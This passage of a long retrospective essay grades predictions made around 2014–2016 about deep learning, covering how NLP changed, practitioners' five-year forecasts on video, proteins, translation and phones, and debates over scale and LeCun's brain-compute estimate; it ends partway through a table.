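Jordan's complaint about the results was accurate in 2014, but his doubt about the mechanism was wrong. Wang and colleagues attributed the progress on GLUE to larger models, more computing power, more data and better network designs such as the transformer. The designers of BERT and its successors gave them no rules of grammar. In an oral history of the field by Quanta Magazine (2025), the NLP researcher Ray Mooney admitted he had not realised that a "very conceptually wrong model" could do amazing things with enough data.

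Manning didn't explain why he was less worried than Jordan, but his essay suggests a reason. He thought many linguistic categories have blurred edges, which vectors can represent better than rules can. In the phrase "the getting the gold into Erewhon", from a Samuel Butler novel, "getting" follows "the" like a noun but takes an object like a verb. A vector can represent the word as something between a noun and a verb.

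The linguist Norbert Hornstein replied to the essay in a blog post, *Never thought I would say this* (2015). He objected that blurred examples don't prove that the underlying categories are blurred. His forecast was more definite than Manning's. Unless deep learning researchers built the structural constraints of language into their systems, he expected them to ignore the hard part of the problem, restrict the problem until it became easy, or keep promising a solution in five years. One of his readers disagreed, finding it hard to imagine that a system with insights from grammatical theory would beat a massive "dumb" network.

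The reader was right about the engineering. Another commenter raised the scientific question of whether a machine could learn a language from the roughly 30 million words available to a child. The success of large models does not settle that question. Meta trained its 405-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens of text, about 500,000 times as much as a child gets.

Manning had hoped that researchers would build networks that work out the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts. His own group had tried this by connecting the network in the shape of the sentence's grammatical tree, but the transformer won without any such tree in its design. In 2019 John Hewitt and Manning found that BERT had learned something like one anyway. They looked for a table of numbers B, the same for every sentence, such that

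‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j in the tree

where hᵢ and hⱼ are BERT's vectors for the two words, and the double bars give the length of a vector. In "The dog that chased the cats barked", "cats" stands next to "barked", but the path between them in the tree has three links, through "chased" and "dog". "Dog" is one link from "barked", although four words separate them. Hewitt and Manning found that a single B could recover much of this structure from BERT's vectors, though it failed on a comparable network with random weights.

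### What became of the linguists' resources

Manning recommended two projects as examples of the design work that NLP needed. He contributed to one of them, Universal Dependencies, in which linguists mark the grammatical links between words using the same labels for every language. In "She sold books", the central word is "sold", with "she" as its subject and "books" as its object. A Japanese translation puts the verb last but has the same links. The collection of labelled sentences grew from 10 languages in January 2015 to more than 170 in 2025.

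The other project, Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), records who does what to whom and leaves out most of the grammar. The sentence "The boy wants to go" mentions the boy only once, but AMR links him to both verbs because he is the one who wants and the one who would go. By 2020 linguists had annotated about 59,000 English sentences this way, and related projects have since extended the approach to other languages.

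Both survived as research projects but did not become a standard part of the systems people use. On SQuAD, the 2016 system depended heavily on grammatical links, while BERT needed none. In 2024 Zhijing Jin and colleagues gave language models AMR descriptions along with the text in five kinds of task, which hurt performance more often than it helped.

Linguistic annotation did become more useful for studying models. In 2020 Ethan Chi, Hewitt and Manning used Universal Dependencies annotations to show that a version of BERT trained on many languages represents grammatical links in similar ways across 11 of them. The annotations also remain useful for research on language itself, such as comparing word order across languages.

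Manning's claim that linguistics would remain central was therefore partly right. People still have to decide what a system should do with language and how to tell whether it succeeds, and linguists designed some of the best tests. But linguists mostly stopped designing the systems themselves, which he had expected them to keep doing.

### Was NLP flattened?

Lawrence was right if he meant the field's methods. By 2020 pre-trained transformers had replaced most specialised systems. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 affected even researchers who already worked with neural networks. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalled in Quanta Magazine's history that many of the problems his colleagues were working on disappeared in a day. Tom McCoy, another researcher, said that whole types of research were no longer interesting or practical for academics.

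Lawrence gave no date for his forecast, but he was wrong if he meant that natural language processing would disappear as a field. The ACL's annual conference received about 1,300 papers in 2015 and more than 8,000 in 2025. The field did lose some control over the technology, since many of the new papers study language models that only companies can afford to train.

Even the people who correctly expected deep learning to transform language did not foresee the method that did it. Asked in about 2023 whether experts had seen ChatGPT coming, Manning called it "a shocking surprise", according to Stanford Engineering's *The future of computational linguistics*. Until about 2017, he said, researchers valued language models for making text fluent and for helping with speech recognition. He added that no one thought predicting the next word would lead to understanding or to whole stories.

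### Where language models still fall short

In the same interview, Manning said that translation was "definitely not a solved problem". He was more worried that models invent facts and state them as confidently as true ones. He expected engineers to reduce this gradually, but thought that eliminating it would take deeper changes in how the models work.

Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in September 2025 that the usual tests make the problem worse by rewarding guesses. If a right answer scores 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know". If a wrong answer scored −1, guessing would average −0.8 points, and "I don't know" would be the better answer.

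Language models are also still weaker in languages with little written text. OpenAI tested GPT-5 in August 2025 on exam questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages. It answered about 91% correctly in Spanish, 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba, a language with tens of millions of speakers but relatively little text online. It therefore made about twice as many errors in Yoruba as in Spanish. These scores may overstate the model's ability, because choosing an answer is easier than writing well in the language. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have far less text than Yoruba and rarely appear in such tests.

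Linguists' work can still make a direct difference for these languages. Kalamang, spoken by fewer than 200 people in Indonesia, is almost absent from the internet. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. The model then translated about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. In a 2025 paper, Seth Aycock and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit in similar tests came from the translated examples in the grammar book, not from its explanations. Grammatical information did help with other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was correct. They concluded that more translated sentences would be the most useful data to collect for translating such languages.

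## Five-year forecasts by practitioners

One of the opinions that Manning quoted came with deadlines. In November 2014 Hinton took questions from the public on Reddit. He said he would be disappointed if in five years no system could "watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened". He also expected that in a few years a chip in someone's ear would decode English "just like a real Babel fish". (The Babel fish, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, translates any language for the person who puts it in their ear.)

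A year later RE•WORK, which organises conferences on deep learning, asked researchers and company executives what to expect in the next five years, and published twelve answers from thirteen people (RE•WORK, 2015). Everyone answered the same question at the same time, so these forecasts are less likely to have been selected because they came true.

The thirteen were still not a fair sample of the field. They answered the question in a series of interviews with RE•WORK's conference speakers, few of whom had reason to predict that their subject would stall. Several also had something to sell. Eli David, chief technology officer of Deep Instinct, described his company as the first to use deep learning for cybersecurity and expected others to follow. Nigel Duffy, chief technology officer of Sentient Technologies, said that AI would be the bridge between data and better decisions.

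Many of the answers are too general to grade. Charlie Tang, a doctoral student in Toronto, for example, expected deep learning to succeed at "harder and harder problems", which would be true of almost any field that is making progress. Fourteen forecasts are specific enough to grade, including Hinton's two.

### Telling the story of a video

In the same Reddit session, Hinton called answering questions about pictures a better form of the Turing test, according to KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014). He said that programs that manipulate symbols without understanding them can fool people, because people read meaning into the answers. Programs that tell stories about videos could also fool people, since a fluent story can be wrong.

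His five years ended in November 2019. The usual task at the time was much easier than the one he had set. *A Comprehensive Review of the Video-to-Text Problem* (Perez-Martin, Bustos and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers mostly used clips of 5 to 20 seconds that showed a single event, and had the system write one sentence about each. Even then, the systems often wrote ungrammatical sentences.

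The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a yearly contest in captioning clips of this kind. Raters watched a clip, read one caption and scored from 0 to 100 how well it described the clip. To catch careless raters, NIST included deliberately spoiled captions, for example changing "A man and a woman are dancing on a table" to "A horse and a woman are dancing on a table", and gave less weight to raters who didn't score these lower. When researchers first tried this method, on entries from 2016, captions written by people scored 88.2%. *Evaluation of Automatic Video Captioning Using Direct Assessment* (2017) gives this as an estimate of what a system would score if it had solved the problem.

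No system had done so by Hinton's deadline. People's captions beat the automatic ones in *TRECVID 2019* (2020), and *TRECVID 2020* (2021) again found that no system reached the human level. People used about 20 words per caption, while the best team's systems used 13 to 15. In a second task, that team's system ranked 1,720 sentences by how well they fitted a video. NIST had added 20 nonsense sentences to each list, some of them random words. The nonsense sentences had a median rank of 461, well above the middle of the list, so the system was often matching words to pictures even when the sentence made little sense.

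A harder contest came closer to what Hinton had described. It used ActivityNet Captions, a collection of about 20,000 YouTube videos averaging two minutes each. A system had to find the separate events in each video, between three and four on average, and describe each one. The main score, METEOR, resembles the F1 used for SQuAD but also gives credit for synonyms. The best entry listed in *Streamlined Dense Video Captioning* (2019) scored 8.53 out of 100. *Activitynet 2019 Task 3* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2019) described a system that raised this to 9.91, and *Team RUC_AIM3 Technical Report at Activitynet 2020 Task 2* (2020) reported 9.894.

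Two people rarely describe an event in the same words, so even a person would score far below 100. But progress had paused. An early version of the 2020 system scored 12.42 when given the correct start and end of every event, which suggests that finding the events was a large part of the difficulty.

The change came when companies connected large language models to image networks. In February 2024 Google showed its Gemini 1.5 model a 44-minute silent Buster Keaton film and asked about events in the plot. This was a better demonstration than most because a silent film has no dialogue to read. However, the film dates from 1924, and the model could have read summaries of it.

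The product that best matches Hinton's wording is YouTube's own "Ask" button. YouTube tested it from 2023 and released it officially in 2025, according to 9to5Google's *YouTube's conversational 'Ask' button is rolling out to TV apps*. Viewers can ask about the video they are watching, in more than 40 languages. According to Google's *Learn more about Ask YouTube on the watch page when viewing videos*, the answers draw on information from YouTube and the web, so a correct answer need not come from the pictures.

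*Video-MME-v2* (2026) tested how much these models understand from watching 800 videos, averaging about ten minutes each. More than 80% of the videos came out in 2025 or later, and the researchers left out classic films. They wrote four related questions for each video. In one example, a character fakes his own death, and the questions move from the visible signs of death to the details that don't fit, and then to the purpose of the deception.

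The scoring gives less credit for lucky guesses. In groups of four questions that test one skill, a model with N right answers gets (N/4)², so two right answers earn 25% of the points, not 50%. A model with an independent 70% chance of answering each question correctly would average about 54% on these groups. In groups that follow a chain of reasoning, answers after the first mistake earn no points. Human experts scored 90.7, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.4. Reasoning at length before answering improved models' scores when they had subtitles but sometimes lowered their scores when they had only the pictures.

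Other tests support this. *DataVista* (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro complete videos that present data, with sound. It answered 59.4% of the questions about the narrative correctly, compared with 86.8% for people. In *LF-VideoQA* (2026), which asked questions about feature films, one model that read the screenplay scored 0.505 out of 1, while a system that worked from the film scored 0.332, even with help finding the relevant scenes. Newer models may do better, but high scores on older tests would be poor evidence of it, because a model can often get them without following a story. *Video-Index* (2026) shuffled the frames in 51 tests, which put the events in the wrong order, and a typical score kept 96% of its value.

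Hinton was right about the direction. He named no particular method for video, and his date was wrong by at least four years.

Ian Goodfellow, then at Google, made a similar but less demanding forecast, telling RE•WORK he expected that within five years neural networks would "summarize what happens in a video clip". By the end of 2020, they could describe a few seconds of video in one sentence, so he was right about the date if that counts as a summary. The forecast was less daring than it sounds, because Perez-Martin and colleagues list several systems from 2013 to 2015 that already wrote sentences about short videos.

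### Generating short videos

Goodfellow also expected networks to generate short videos. He knew image generation from his own work, having introduced generative adversarial networks in 2014. In this method, two networks train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator classifies pictures as real or generated. Backpropagation adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them.

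Clark, Donahue and Simonyan extended the method to video at DeepMind in *Adversarial Video Generation on Complex Datasets* (2019). They trained their model on about 500,000 YouTube clips of people doing 600 activities, such as cutting a watermelon. The main obstacle was the number of pixels. A clip of 48 frames, each 128 pixels square, has 786,432 pixels, and the discriminator has to compare distant frames to detect, for example, an object that leaves the scene and returns in a different colour.

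Clark and colleagues therefore used two discriminators. One checked eight randomly chosen full-size frames (131,072 pixels) for badly drawn objects. The other checked all 48 frames at half the width and height (196,608 pixels) for unnatural movement. Together they processed 58% fewer pixels than a single discriminator would have if it had checked all 48 frames at full size.

The longest clips lasted four seconds, but those at the largest size, 256 by 256 pixels, had only 12 frames and lasted about one second. Textures such as forests looked good, but objects were harder to keep intact in larger pictures. Goodfellow had predicted only short videos, so his forecast came true on time.

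Veo 3, which Google released in May 2025, produced eight-second clips in high definition with matching sound and speech. Such a clip has about 400 million pixels, or 500 times as many as DeepMind's longest. YouTube (2026) announced tools for remixing its short videos with a newer Google model. The leading systems now use a different method, diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture or video remains. Goodfellow didn't name a method in his answer, so his mechanism is too vague to grade against either the 2019 result or the later switch to diffusion.

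### Protein structure

Goodfellow's most unusual forecast was that neural networks would become an important tool in other scientific disciplines. He gave the example of networks that model genes, drugs and proteins and then help to design medicines.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Measuring a protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. By 2020 researchers knew the amino acid sequences of roughly 180 million proteins but the shapes of only about 170,000.

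Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested every two years how well computers can predict the shape from the sequence. The organisers use proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answer. The main score is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of their measured position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If 70% are within 1 ångström, 85% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 87.5. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, regards a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

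For the hardest proteins, those with no known relative of similar shape, the best typical score was about 40 in 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold system raised it to just under 60 in 2018. On 30 November 2020 the organisers announced that the second AlphaFold had a median score of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 overall.

The second AlphaFold works in three stages:

1. It searches databases for related proteins from other species and lines up their sequences. Suppose that position 20 usually has a positive charge and position 85 a negative one. If relatives with a negative charge at position 20 tend to have a positive one at position 85, the two positions probably attract each other, and touch in the folded protein.
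2. A network built on attention passes information back and forth between the aligned sequences and a table with an entry for every pair of positions. Distances have to be consistent. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C cannot be far apart, and the design of the network encourages it to respect this.
3. A last set of layers turns the table into coordinates in space and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

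AlphaFold learned from measured protein shapes, which served as labels. It also learned without labels by filling in hidden amino acids in the aligned sequences, much as BERT fills in missing words. Attention and learning from unlabelled data, two of the methods people were hoping for in 2015, helped it predict protein shapes, a problem that hardly anyone in deep learning was discussing then.

DeepMind published the method and the program in July 2021, and within a year it had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, and David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins. By then, neural networks had also taken over much of the design work. In 2023 Baker's group described a diffusion method that starts with a random cloud of positions and gradually turns it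 into a plausible protein, such as one that binds to a chosen target.

Medicines have taken longer. In February 2020 researchers at MIT trained a network on 2,335 molecules to predict which ones stop bacteria from growing, then used it to search about 6,000 existing compounds. It picked out a former diabetes drug candidate, which they named halicin. Halicin killed several resistant bacteria in mice or in the laboratory. In 2025 Insilico Medicine reported a trial of a lung drug. Networks had helped to choose the drug's target and design its molecule. Over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo, but the trial had only 71 patients in four groups, too few to establish that the drug works.

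Goodfellow was right about the direction and the mechanism. He was partly right about the date, since protein modelling arrived within weeks of the deadline but drug design was still at an early stage.

### A translator in the ear

According to *hintons ama is must read* (2015), a copy of Hinton's Reddit answers, he expected his Babel fish to use one encoder and one decoder for each language, trained so that every pairing works. An encoder turns a sentence into vectors, and a decoder turns the vectors into a sentence. With 25 languages there are 600 directions of translation (25 × 24), but his plan needs only 25 encoders and 25 decoders. To work with every decoder, an encoder would have to represent the thought behind a sentence in a way that doesn't depend on the language. If 25 encoders and one decoder fitted on a chip, Hinton wrote, "maybe it could go in your ear".

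In November 2016 Google trained a single encoder and a single decoder for many languages. A marker at the start of the text specified the language to translate into. The system could translate between some pairs of languages without training examples for those pairs. In 2020 Facebook released a model that translated directly among 100 languages without going through English. Hinton was right that systems could share what they learn across languages, but they did not need separate networks for each language.

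The device took longer to arrive than the translation method. In 2017 Google began selling earbuds that gave access to its translation app, but the translation ran on the phone and Google's servers, and the two speakers had to take turns. Apple added live translation to some of its AirPods in September 2025, for five languages at first, and Google released a test version for any headphones that December. Apple's translation runs on an iPhone, whereas Hinton imagined a chip in the ear. Eleven years is also longer than the "few" he forecast, so his date was wrong.

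### Phones

Christian Szegedy of Google had led the design of GoogLeNet, the ImageNet winner of 2014. He told RE•WORK that, thanks to improved designs and training, new vision networks needed only a fifth to a tenth of the computation of better-known ones from a year earlier and were at least as good. He was convinced that deep learning would run on cheap phones "even without extra hardware support".

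In 2017, Google's MobileNet reduced the computation needed to process images by splitting the work of a ConvNet layer into two steps. An ordinary layer computes each output from a 3-by-3 patch of every input channel, where a channel maps one feature across the picture. With 256 input and 256 output channels, this takes 9 × 256 × 256, or 589,824, multiplications at every position. MobileNet first filters each channel separately (9 × 256) and then mixes the channels at each position (256 × 256), for a total of 67,840, almost nine times fewer. It classified 70.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly on the first guess with 4.2 million weights, while a leading network of 2014 needed 138 million to reach 71.5%.

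In 2018 Google's translation app began running neural networks on the phone itself, with files of about 40 megabytes per language. Szegedy was right about the direction, the mechanism and the date. His forecast doesn't extend to the largest language models, which still run in data centres. Phone makers did add special hardware, and by 2026 recent phones could run small language models, usually with its help.

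### Bigger parts, deeper networks and robots

Andrej Karpathy, who was finishing his doctorate at Stanford and had joined the new laboratory OpenAI as a researcher, expected people to assemble large systems from parts. Some parts would be pre-trained on different data, and the whole system would then be fine-tuned together. He pointed out that a ConvNet, once among the largest networks, had already become a small box in the diagrams of newer ones.

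This forecast held up well in video captioning. According to NIST's records, one entry in the 2024 contest used GoogLeNet only to select frames. LLaVA, a pre-trained model, then captioned those frames, and a pre-trained transformer merged the captions into one sentence. LLaVA was itself built from the image network CLIP and the language model Llama 2. Another participating team built its video-search systems from several pre-trained models, including CLIP, according to NIST's *Proceedings*.

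Karpathy was right that systems would get bigger and reuse pre-trained parts, but less accurate in expecting them to become more complex. One design, the transformer, replaced many specialised ones, and in December 2021 he remarked on how similar the networks for vision, speech and language had become.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, expected "much deeper models". He was right compared with the 10 to 20 layers typical of earlier image networks, since GPT-3 had 96 layers in 2020. But the 152-layer residual network came out in the same month as his forecast, and depth has grown little since. Meta's 405-billion-weight model of 2024 has 126 layers. GPT-3 had almost 3,000 times as many weights as the residual network but fewer layers, so most of the growth came from wider layers. Sutskever also expected models to learn from many fewer examples. GPT-3 could learn a new task from a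 handful of examples, but only after training on hundreds of billions of words.

Goodfellow expected neural networks to become the standard solution in robotics as well as in language, but progress in robotics was slower. In October 2019 OpenAI showed a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube, though it succeeded only 20% of the time when the cube was fully scrambled. A neural network controlled the fingers, while an ordinary program calculated which faces to turn. Duffy had forecast this arrangement to RE•WORK, with deep learning used for perception and other methods for tasks such as reasoning. Self-driving cars of the time combined methods in a similar way.

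Slashdot's *AI Godfather Geoff Hinton* records that in November 2020 Hinton was impressed by recent work at Google in which a robot could open a drawer, take out a block and describe what it was doing. He said it was hard to claim that such a system doesn't understand its own actions. From 2023 Google DeepMind and others trained single networks that turn a camera image and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Such networks now dominate research on general-purpose robots, but most factory robots still repeat preprogrammed movements.

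### The grades

The last column gives grades for direction, mechanism and date, in that order. RE•WORK's question set a deadline of December 2020 for everyone except Hinton.

| Forecast | End of 2020 | 2026 | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton: a system that tells the story of a YouTube video | Short captions, worse than people's | Answers about whole videos, still worse than people's | Right, too vague, wrong |
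| Hinton: an in-ear translator | Earbuds relay a phone's translations, one speaker at a time | Live translation in earbuds, computed elsewhere | Right, partly right, wrong |
| Goodfellow: summaries of video clips | One sentence for a few seconds | Summaries of long videos | Right, too vague, right |
| Goodfellow: short generated videos | Four seconds, small and silent | High definition, with sound | Right, too vague, right |
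| Goodfellow: neural networks as the standard for language | Pre-trained transformers lead | The same, with few rivals | Right, right, right |
| Goodfellow: neural networks as the standard for robotics | Mostly in research, beside older methods | Standard in much research, not in factories | Right, partly right, wrong |
| Goodfellow: networks that model proteins and help design medicines | AlphaFold; early drug searches | Designed proteins; drugs in trials | Right, right, partly right |
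| Sutskever: much deeper models | About 100 layers | Little deeper | Right, too vague, right |
| Sutskever: far fewer training examples | Fewer for a new task, far more in pre-training | The same | Partly right, too vague, partly right |
| Szegedy: networks on cheap phones | Common for images, speech and translation | Small language models on recent phones | Right, right, right |
| Karpathy: large systems made from pre-trained parts | Fine-tuned transformers | Common, but with more uniform parts | Right, partly right, right |
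| Duffy: hybrids in which other methods reason | Common in cars and games | Language models do much of the reasoning | Right, partly right, right |
| Graves and Kavukcuoglu (DeepMind): more multimodal learning, which combines text, pictures and sound | A growing research topic | Normal in leading models | Right, too vague, right |
| Graves and Kavukcuoglu: more reinforcement learning | Famous in games, rare in products | Part of training most chatbots | Right, too vague, right |

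Thirteen of the 14 forecasts were right about direction, and one was partly right. Three were right about mechanism, four were partly right and seven were too vague. Nine were right about the date, two were partly right and three were wrong.

Getting the direction right was not very impressive, because every forecast said that something would improve or spread, and such forecasts rarely fail in a field growing that fast. The dates are better evidence of skill, though some of them were easy too. The forecast of an "increase" in multimodal learning needed only a few more papers to come true. Goodfellow's forecast about language is probably the most impressive success, since Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley, answering the same question, still listed beating the existing methods on language as something researchers had to figure out.

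All three wrong dates were too early. Two were for devices that have to work in the physical world, which takes more than a better network. Hinton, the only forecaster who chose his own deadlines, missed both of them.

Duffy's forecast looked sound in 2020. By 2026, language models were doing much of the reasoning he had expected other methods to do, although they often use ordinary software for calculations. His forecast covered only five years, so the later change doesn't make it wrong.

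### What nobody mentioned

None of the thirteen people mentioned conversation. They expected better recognition of speech and text, but no one described a general assistant that answers questions on any subject or suggested that a network trained to predict the next word could become one. They also didn't mention attention, which had already improved translation, or writing computer programs, which became one of the main commercial uses of language models.

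The practitioners also said little about cost. Szegedy expected networks to become cheaper to run, and Daniel McDuff of Affectiva, a company that analyses facial expressions, hoped that one or two graphics chips would be enough to build accurate systems. They were right for many tasks, but none of the practitioners forecast that the leading laboratories would train single models on thousands of chips at once, as Meta did when it used up to 16,000 for its 405-billion-weight model.

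Finally, none of the practitioners mentioned harm. Goodfellow foresaw generated videos but did not say that people might use them to deceive or humiliate others. In late 2017, two years into the five-year forecast period, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in.

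## Scale: how far would larger networks go, and how soon?

None of RE•WORK's thirteen practitioners forecast how large training runs would become, but other people were already arguing about scale. Scale here means the number of weights, the amount of data and the computing power, which tend to grow together. Some researchers expected this growth to solve many of the remaining problems with existing methods, while others thought the easy gains were nearly over. LeCun estimated how many years computers would need to match the brain.

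### What a person can do in a tenth of a second

In January 2015 Sutskever, in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, argued from the speed of human perception that large networks could solve a wide range of hard problems. He was still at Google, and his argument has four steps:

1. A human neuron fires at most about 100 times a second.
2. If a person can do something in 0.1 seconds, each neuron has had time to fire only about ten times. The brain must therefore do it in about ten steps, although billions of neurons may work in parallel at each step.
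3. A network with ten layers also works in ten steps. If an artificial unit can do about as much as a neuron, a large enough ten-layer network can do the same task.
4. The network doesn't have to be impossibly large, because the brain isn't.

People can recognise a face or understand a spoken word in a fraction of a second. Sutskever added that if even one person had learned to do some complex task that quickly, this would be convincing evidence that a network could do it too.

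He admitted that the third step was a plausible hypothesis, not a scientific fact, because real neurons may be much more powerful than artificial ones. The argument also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. His evidence that training would find them was experience that stochastic gradient descent usually worked, though theory did not guarantee it.

Sutskever had found an exception himself. In the parity problem, a network must determine whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. He could train a network to do this for strings of 25 and 29 digits, but never for 31. Changing any one digit reverses the answer, so no digit is informative by itself. He suspected that networks learn obvious patterns first and build up to complicated ones, and parity has no obvious patterns.

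Bengio objected in a comment under the post that the same reasons would seem to apply to kernel machines, the family of methods that includes the support vector machine. Kernel machines had not been as successful, so power and size could not be the whole explanation.

Sutskever also estimated how much data is enough to train a large network. If a computer stores each weight as 32 binary digits, a network with N weights has at most 2³²ᴺ possible settings. A theorem from 1984 implies that the number of examples needed to guarantee against overfitting is at most proportional to the logarithm of this, or roughly 32N. A network overfits when it does well on the training examples but badly on new ones. If only four digits of each weight matter, 4N examples are enough. The 2012 ImageNet winner had 60 million weights, so 4N would be 240 million pictures, but it was trained successfully on 1.2 million.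 The theorem gives a sufficient number of examples, and networks often need far fewer.

His recipe was to collect a very large set of labelled examples and train a large, deep network on it. He wrote that a 50-layer ConvNet with the right weights could clearly match people at recognising objects. By the end of the year, residual networks had matched people on ImageNet, judging by the usual estimate of human error.

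Ilya Sutskever was right about how much size and depth would matter, but he expected the data to have labels. Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015* quotes him calling supervised learning the most successful part of machine learning "by far", and in his post he described unsupervised learning as "completely mysterious". Three years later he was one of the four OpenAI researchers behind GPT, which learned mostly from unlabelled text. He gave no dates, so his forecast is too vague to grade on timing.

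Sutskever's argument fits language models better than he could have known. Writing an essay takes hours, but a fluent speaker chooses the next word in a fraction of a second, and a language model produces text by making that choice repeatedly. But people also plan and revise, which takes longer than a tenth of a second. Reasoning models get more steps by writing down their intermediate results.

### Could existing methods be enough?

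In November 2015 Karpathy published *Short Story on AI: A Cognitive Discontinuity*, about where scaled-up supervised learning might lead. It is fiction, so it can't be graded as a forecast, but it shows that a researcher who was about to join OpenAI took the idea seriously.

In November 2016, Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety, put the chance that people would build "prosaic AGI" at more than 10%. He meant an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could replicate human behaviour without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He argued that the previous 30 years had shown that learning algorithms with a great deal of data and computing power do surprisingly well against methods that require an understanding of how to think. If prosaic AGI was possible at all, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years (2026 to 2036).

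No single outcome can prove a probability of 10% wrong, and most of the period his forecast covers is still ahead. His estimate now looks low, since the transformer and reasoning models are mainly new ways of arranging and training networks, not new theories of intelligence. Christiano thought that if such a system became superhuman, it would most likely be trained with reinforcement learning. Companies do use reinforcement learning, but only after pre-training on text has produced most of a model's abilities.

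### The case against bigger networks

Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher, was more pessimistic. In a 2016 blog post, he wrote that the easy advances in deep learning were running out and that better network designs alone were unlikely to help. In 2026, he said he had got his predictions about deep learning's impact wrong.

The transformer, a better architecture, appeared the year after his post. There were also more easy gains left than he thought, because enlarging a network that already works takes money and engineering but few new ideas. He was therefore wrong about the direction. He was partly right about the mechanism, though. His word "alone" was accurate, since a transformer trained only on the labelled data of 2016 would not have become a chatbot.

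Michael Jordan had already expressed similar doubts about language. In *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions* (2016), the psychologist Gary Marcus thought brute force was great for tasks such as speech recognition, but he wanted researchers to learn from psychology how people do other tasks.

The evidence in 2016 may have been biased in the sceptics' favour. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, the independent writer gwern argues that researchers with small computers and little data do best by building their own knowledge into a system. A general method that learns everything from data looks worst at that stage, even if it would do best at a larger scale. It then attracts little funding, so nobody tests it at that scale. The history of backpropagation in the 1990s fits this account.

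Supporters of any failing method can say it only needs a bigger computer. Gwern concedes that such appeals sounded more like wishful thinking than science, and that the believers could not prove their case in advance. The sceptics' conclusion was wrong but not unreasonable given the results they had.

Karpathy later tried to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of scale. In *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025), he describes rebuilding a ConvNet that LeCun had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. He quickly halved the error by applying 33 years of improvements in methods, but to reduce it further he needed ten times as many training examples and much longer training. The exact split means little because this was one tiny network, but the result suggests that better methods and greater scale work best together.

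### LeCun's thirty years

In February 2016, LeCun compared computers with the brain in *L'apprentissage Profond*, his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France. In his slides, he multiplied the brain's 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ synapses per neuron and 10 signals per synapse per second to get 10¹⁶ operations a second. A $3,000 graphics card of the time could do 8 × 10¹² a second.

Dividing one by the other gives a factor of 1,250. LeCun used a rounder and more cautious 10,000, then raised it to a million because "synapses are complicated". He converted this into years with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, usually put at two years. The usual figure for computing speed is 18 months. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings (2²⁰), or 30 years. The slide gives "2045?" as the date.

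A million-fold increase takes log(1,000,000) / log(g) years, where g is the yearly growth factor. In April 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues published a study of about 500 AI supercomputers, which are large groups of chips that can work on one training run. The speed of the leading ones had grown by a factor of 2.5 each year since 2019. On a logarithmic scale, about half of this growth came from faster chips and half from using more of them.

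| Growth | Factor per year | Years for a million-fold increase | Date, starting from 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years | 1.41 | 40 | 2056 |
| Doubling every 18 months (LeCun) | 1.59 | 30 | 2046 |
| Speed of the chips in AI supercomputers | 1.6 | 29 | 2045 |
| Speed of leading AI supercomputers | 2.5 | 15 | 2031 |

The speed per chip grew at almost exactly the rate LeCun had assumed, at least for the years in the study. Designers achieved part of the gain by using fewer digits for each number, which neural networks tolerate well, and the chips also became much more expensive than $3,000.

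His calculation left out spending. It follows a single processor, but companies bought more processors every year and joined them together. If the number of chips also multiplies by 1.6 each year, the wait falls from about 30 years to 15.

Even 15 years is too long if the calculation counts whole machines, because the starting point was one graphics card. A million such cards could do 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The chips that Meta used for its 405-billion-weight model can each do about 10¹⁵, so 8,000 of them would match the million cards, and Meta used up to 16,000 in 2024. On this measure, computers passed LeCun's threshold at least 21 years before 2045.

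### What the brain comparison was worth

Passing the threshold did not produce a machine as intelligent as a person. LeCun had warned in the same slides that computing power "is not the whole story", that Moore's law might not last and that researchers still had to understand the principles of learning. He compared the brain to a bird, which shares basic principles with an aeroplane even though the aeroplane has no feathers and doesn't flap its wings.

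The comparison was also very uncertain. LeCun multiplied his estimate by 100 because synapses are complex, and nobody knows whether that factor is too high or too low. This guess accounts for ten of his 30 years.

It is also unclear which quantities to compare. A brain's speed is measured in operations per second, but a network's abilities depend heavily on training compute, the total number of operations used to train it. A fairer comparison would multiply the brain's speed by the time a person spends learning, which is about 10⁹ seconds for thirty years.

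| Learner | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Brain, simple synapses, 30 years | 10²⁵ |
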